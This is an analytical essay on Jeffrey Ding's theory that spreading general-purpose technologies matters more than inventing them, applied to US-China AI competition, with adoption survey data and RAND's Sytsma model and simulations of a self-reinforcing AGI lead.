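Germany and Japan show that a country can dominate celebrated new industries without becoming the productivity leader. There is much weaker evidence that adoption can make up for weak invention, because none of the winners was a weak inventor. Henry Cort, an Englishman, patented the process that made wrought iron cheap. Americans developed many of the machine tools their factories relied on, and later the microprocessor. A lead in invention can also make adoption easier, as it did with electricity, so the cases cannot fully separate the effects of invention and adoption.

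Machine tools come closest to doing so. Henry Maudslay and other British engineers pioneered precision machine tools early in the nineteenth century, yet by the 1850s the British government was buying American machinery to make rifles at its Enfield armoury. Britain had lost its lead, though to a country that was by then inventing a great deal itself.

In a separate 2023 article, *The Diffusion Deficit*, Ding adds the early postwar Soviet Union as a case that shows the importance of diffusion. The Soviet Union was capable of impressive inventions, but central planning gave factory managers little incentive to adopt new technology, so its weak diffusion had causes well beyond a shortage of engineering skills.

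In his thesis, Ding also considers two rival explanations of the three historical cases. The first is that foreign threats push governments to support new technology. The second, known as varieties of capitalism, is that different kinds of market economy suit different kinds of innovation. The second is hard to dismiss because the winner each time was Britain or the United States, two countries with relatively free markets. Britain's loss of the lead to the United States suggests that free markets were not enough, but three cases are too few to say how much free markets contributed.

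Inventions also crossed borders fairly easily in all three cases. Britain tried to prevent this by banning skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricting machinery exports until 1843. But Samuel Slater left for America in 1789 after memorizing the design of a British spinning mill, and within a few years he was running one in Rhode Island. No leader in the three revolutions kept a general-purpose technology from its main rivals for decades, so the cases can't show how much skill at adoption would help a country against such a leader.

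## The argument over AI competition, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 Jeffrey Ding has applied his theory to the rivalry between the United States and China. He thinks most American assessments overrate China because they count its inventions and overlook how slowly its businesses adopt new technology.

### China's diffusion deficit

Ding uses "diffusion deficit" to mean a strong record in innovation combined with a weak one in adoption. He makes the full argument in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (Ding 2024). In *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding 2023), he gave a congressional commission the main figures, which come from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries on many separate indicators. Ding sorted some of these into innovation indicators, such as the quality of a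 country's top three universities, and diffusion indicators, such as the links between universities and businesses. China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation and 47.2 on diffusion. The United States averaged 11.9 and 26.9, so it led China by about 2 places on innovation and 20 on diffusion.

The size of the two countries probably explains part of this, since any very large country is likely to have three excellent universities and three firms with huge research budgets, whatever the rest of its economy is like. The United States also has a deficit, of 15 places, but China's is more than twice as large. Ding also had evidence that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt cloud computing and industrial software, and a 2017 index of access to information technology put China 83rd in the world, 67 places behind the United States.

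Ding also estimated how many universities could train AI engineers by counting those with at least one researcher who had published a paper at a leading AI conference. He found 159 in the United States and 29 in China. This is an odd measure for his purpose, since his theory is about ordinary engineers and conference papers are a sign of research. When The Wire China interviewed him about his book, his example of the people who matter was Yuan Wenkai, an automated warehouse manager. Yuan graduated from an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong, which presumably would not be included in Ding's count.

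Ding concludes in the book that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy. One reason he gave in the interview is that firms in richer countries can afford more new technology. He accepts that China has spread mobile payments and high-speed rail very quickly. He considers these special cases, because consumers take up cheap apps easily and a government can build railways at a loss, whereas a firm buys expensive industrial software only if it expects a profit.

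Ding challenged the opposing view in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). He writes that national security circles imagine a sprint that the first country to introduce artificial general intelligence (AGI) will win within a few years. He expects a marathon in which countries compete to spread AI, and he devotes most of the paper to a national strategy for it. He had already suggested some policies of this kind to the commission in 2023, saying that the government could help community colleges train AI workers and that it could fund technology centres and field services to help small businesses adopt AI. He also advised Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which gave it technical advice until 1995, and to avoid overhyping China.

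### Who was using AI by 2026

Ding's figures predate the spread of chatbots, so newer adoption data are a fair test of his verdict, but the result depends heavily on how adoption is defined. The US Census Bureau finds that 17 to 20% of American firms use AI, while the figure from a survey of executives in four countries is about 70%.

Differences in firm size could produce a gap that large. In a group of 100 firms, for example, 10 might employ 1,000 people each and use AI, while the other 90 employ 10 people each and do not. Only 10% of the firms would use AI, but 92% of the workers would be at a firm that does. Neither number measures how much of the work AI does, which is what matters for productivity.

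Surveys that compare the two countries disagree almost as much. The first two rows below come from CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, and the third from China Innovation Watch (2026), a newsletter that draws on official Chinese statistics.

| Survey | Who counts as a user | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents who use AI | 57% (North America) | 56% (Greater China) |
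| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Official Chinese data, December 2025 | People who use generative AI | 54.6% | 42.8% |

The United States is level or ahead in every row, which supports Ding, but China has far more users. Microsoft's percentage implies about 150 million Chinese users, 2.6 times the American number, and the official figure a month later is 602 million. The share of people using AI matters more for productivity than the total, but a larger number of users could help Chinese firms earn more and improve their products.

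The figures for industry are harder to believe. According to data cited by a Chinese planning agency, the share of industry using AI rose from 9.6% to 47.5% in one year. American factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, so the 47.5% probably includes many firms that have only begun to try AI.

Robots are a clearer problem for Ding's argument. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), he still listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), an article on Stanford University's annual survey of AI, reported that by April 2026 China was well established as the leader in installing them. China's many factories raise its total, but its lead is still hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to automate.

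Chinese policy has also moved toward Ding's prescription. Ding told The Wire China that Chinese leaders had learned the wrong lesson from past industrial revolutions and were preoccupied with innovation. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that China's leaders aimed to exploit AI as a general-purpose technology and were not trying to reach AGI.

*AI Development in the United States and China*, a study RAND published in August 2026, suggests where this might lead. Its researchers identified 1,181 companies that develop AI from an initial list of 26,629. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) reports that 30% of the Chinese developers work on manufacturing and 26% on transport, compared with 15% of the American developers in each case. American developers are more common in health care and scientific research, and 61% of them sell only software, compared with 26%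 in China. More than half of the Chinese developers belong to a larger company whose main business is something else, such as cars or electricity grids.

That last difference could help adoption. A carmaker that develops its own AI doesn't have to wait for a supplier to invest, which eases the coordination problem in Ding's theory. However, the study counts developers rather than adopters, and a country can have many firms building factory software but few factories using it.

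Martin Chorzempa, an expert on Chinese technology at the Peterson Institute, doubts that China is as far ahead in adoption as many people assume. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), a podcast from October, he distinguishes the race for frontier capabilities from the races for adoption at home and abroad. Some Americans are pessimistic about their own country's adoption, and the Council on Foreign Relations titled an August podcast *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It* (2026). On the evidence so far, a modest American lead in the share of people using AI seems more likely than not, but nobody has good comparable figures on how deeply firms use it.

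The race for adoption abroad complicates Ding's argument because part of it is taking place in the United States. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best. If adoption matters most, American firms gain by using them. The committee considers this dependence dangerous and compares it to American telephone networks' reliance on Huawei equipment, which they later had to remove at great expense.

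### How an early lead could feed on itself

The arguments so far assume that a follower can catch up while both countries are still adopting the technology. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma asks when that would stop being true. He defines a decisive economic advantage as an early lead in AGI that reinforces itself until it becomes lasting economic dominance, and AGI as AI that can replace human workers in every task.

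In this loop, better AI is worth using in more places, and wide use provides data and experience that improve the AI. Wide use also raises income, which pays for more chips and data centres, and these allow still wider use. Meanwhile, rivals shrink the lead by copying the technology, adopting it and building their own data centres.

Sytsma's model tracks four gaps between a leader and a follower: T for the quality of their AI, D for how widely they deploy it, H for their computing hardware and Y for income. The gaps are logarithms, so 0 means that the two are equal and 0.7 means that the leader has about twice as much. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the yearly changes are:

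- Change in T = k₁T + β × (D or H, whichever is smaller)
- Change in D = k₂D + ρT − τ × (D − H, if D is larger than H)
- Change in H = k₃H + μY

The three k's show how each gap would change on its own. A negative k means that the gap closes as the follower catches up. The parameters β, ρ and μ describe the loop. β measures how much deployment improves the technology, ρ measures how strongly better technology increases deployment, and μ measures how much extra income goes into hardware. The τ term limits deployment when there is too little hardware to run it.

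Suppose hardware is plentiful, the technology gap (T) and the deployment gap (D) are both 0.5, and each would shrink by a fifth a year on its own (k₁ = k₂ = −0.2). If β and ρ are 0.1, copying takes 0.10 off the technology gap in a year and learning adds 0.05, so the gap narrows. If β and ρ are 0.9, learning adds 0.45 and the gap widens. The deployment gap widens too, so both effects start from a larger lead the next year.

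There are two main routes to dominance. The first is an intelligence explosion, in which the leader's AI speeds up its own AI research so much that k₁ becomes positive and the technology gap widens by itself. The second is accumulation, which can work even if technology leaks steadily to the follower. When hardware is plentiful, accumulation requires βρ > k₁k₂, so that learning and deployment reinforce each other faster than copying and catch-up reduce the lead. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. When hardware is scarce and capital moves quickly, the condition becomes βμ > k₁(k₃ + μ), and the leader pulls away by spending its extra income on data centres that the follower cannot afford.

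A hardware shortage can therefore stop the flywheel. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, all three k's are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. The flywheel condition holds, since 0.08 is greater than 0.0225, so with unlimited hardware the lead would grow without limit. But the hardware condition fails, because 0.01 is less than 0.015, and the lead stays limited. Slow investment, by contrast, only delays the divergence in income.

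### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma ran the model with 4,000 random combinations. He set the initial head start at 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and checked whether a 100-fold income gap opened within 20 years. A gap that large would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year.

| Head start | Runs with a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs with a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
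|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

About half of all runs reached the 100-fold gap. The two sides converged in roughly a fifth. The rest were diverging, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

Sytsma drew k₁ evenly from a range between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start, and the table doesn't show how likely each outcome is. Those runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme outcomes. I calculate from his ranges that close to 80% of the runs with a positive k₁ reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5 or 6% of the others. The result depends overwhelmingly on whether AI progress speeds up further AI research in a way that the follower can't share.

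The top of that range is also partly guesswork. Sytsma assumed that only the leader would automate AI research, that automation would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter for the quality of the technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay out of the follower's reach. He also notes that if followers caught up faster the further behind they were, as one might expect, the gap could become very large but finite instead of growing forever.

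He then tested whether a follower could stop the loop after the leader had become five times as rich as the follower. The more forceful option, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to computing power and its ability to build more. In its strongest form, it prevented 93% of the extreme outcomes that came from accumulation but only 12% of those with an intelligence explosion. The milder option, which keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, prevented 19% and 1% respectively. It is unclear how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could impose full-stack denial. It might manage if it controlled something the leader's chip industry needs, but the model does not include supply chains or allies, so he could not test this.

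There was usually some time to act. In his own summary of the report, Sytsma says a 100-fold gap took a median of about 10 years to develop with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years through accumulation. Some of the intelligence-explosion runs took only three years.

The earlier example of countries A and B shows how his view differs from Ding's. In that example, A adopted a technology across 2% of its economy a year from year 0, and B started in year 5 at 4% a year. If A also learns from experience, so that its yearly rate rises by one percentage point each year, it finishes in year 13, when B has converted 32% of its economy. A's lead is then about 27% of starting output, instead of the original 4%. But B still catches up in year 30, because A has nothing left to convert.

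A's lead lasts only if its technology keeps improving. Suppose that from year 13 the improvements add 2% of starting output each year, and B gets each one three years late. B then stays 6% of starting output behind for as long as this continues. The lead grows only if the improvements speed up or B's delay gets longer.

### How far behind the followers are

The delay currently looks short. The Stanford survey found in April 2026 that China had nearly closed the performance gap in AI models. In November the House Homeland Security Committee likewise said that Chinese open-weight models performed near the frontier.

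This is good evidence against a long-lasting monopoly on the technology, but the leading American companies have stronger models that they have not released, so comparisons of public models understate their lead. The House committee also concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, an American company that withheld its best model could lengthen the delay before Chinese companies catch up.

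Sytsma adds that matching the leader's models does not close the gaps in deployment or hardware. China might even be the leader here. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026), an analyst at the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes something close to the development flywheel, in which Chinese companies release cheap open models, many people adopt them, and their use leads to improvements that attract more users. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March. But because the models are open, Americans can use many of the improvements too, which weakens any lead the loop gives China.

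Outsiders have a harder time telling how much AI speeds up AI research. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call this the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability. They think the leading laboratories are best placed to measure it, but that each may be reluctant to share its figures because of competition and worries about regulation. Outsiders would then have to rely on indirect signs, which are far less reliable. They write that planners who expect AGI to be far off would need to revise their assumptions if AI systems came to automate more than half of AI research.

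Even a large speed-up would not establish that k₁ is positive, because k₁ concerns the gap between countries. A follower a few months behind can soon use its own models to speed up its research too. But when progress accelerates, the same delay leaves the follower further behind. In the example, if A's improvements added 4% a year instead of 2%, the same three-year delay would leave B 12% behind.

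Governments may act on the fear of a permanent lead long before anyone knows whether one is possible. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race driven by the expectation of such a lead would seriously endanger American security. Sytsma's simulations help explain why. A follower that believes the leader is close to an intelligence explosion, and that late action almost never works, has a reason to sabotage or attack the leader early, even if the belief is wrong.

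Frelinger and Mueller base their proposal on the Cold War, when some strategic developments helped to stabilize the nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against rapidly changing AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or to slow it. An attacker would then have less to gain, and the country would be safer whether the first AGI brought a lasting advantage or a brief one.
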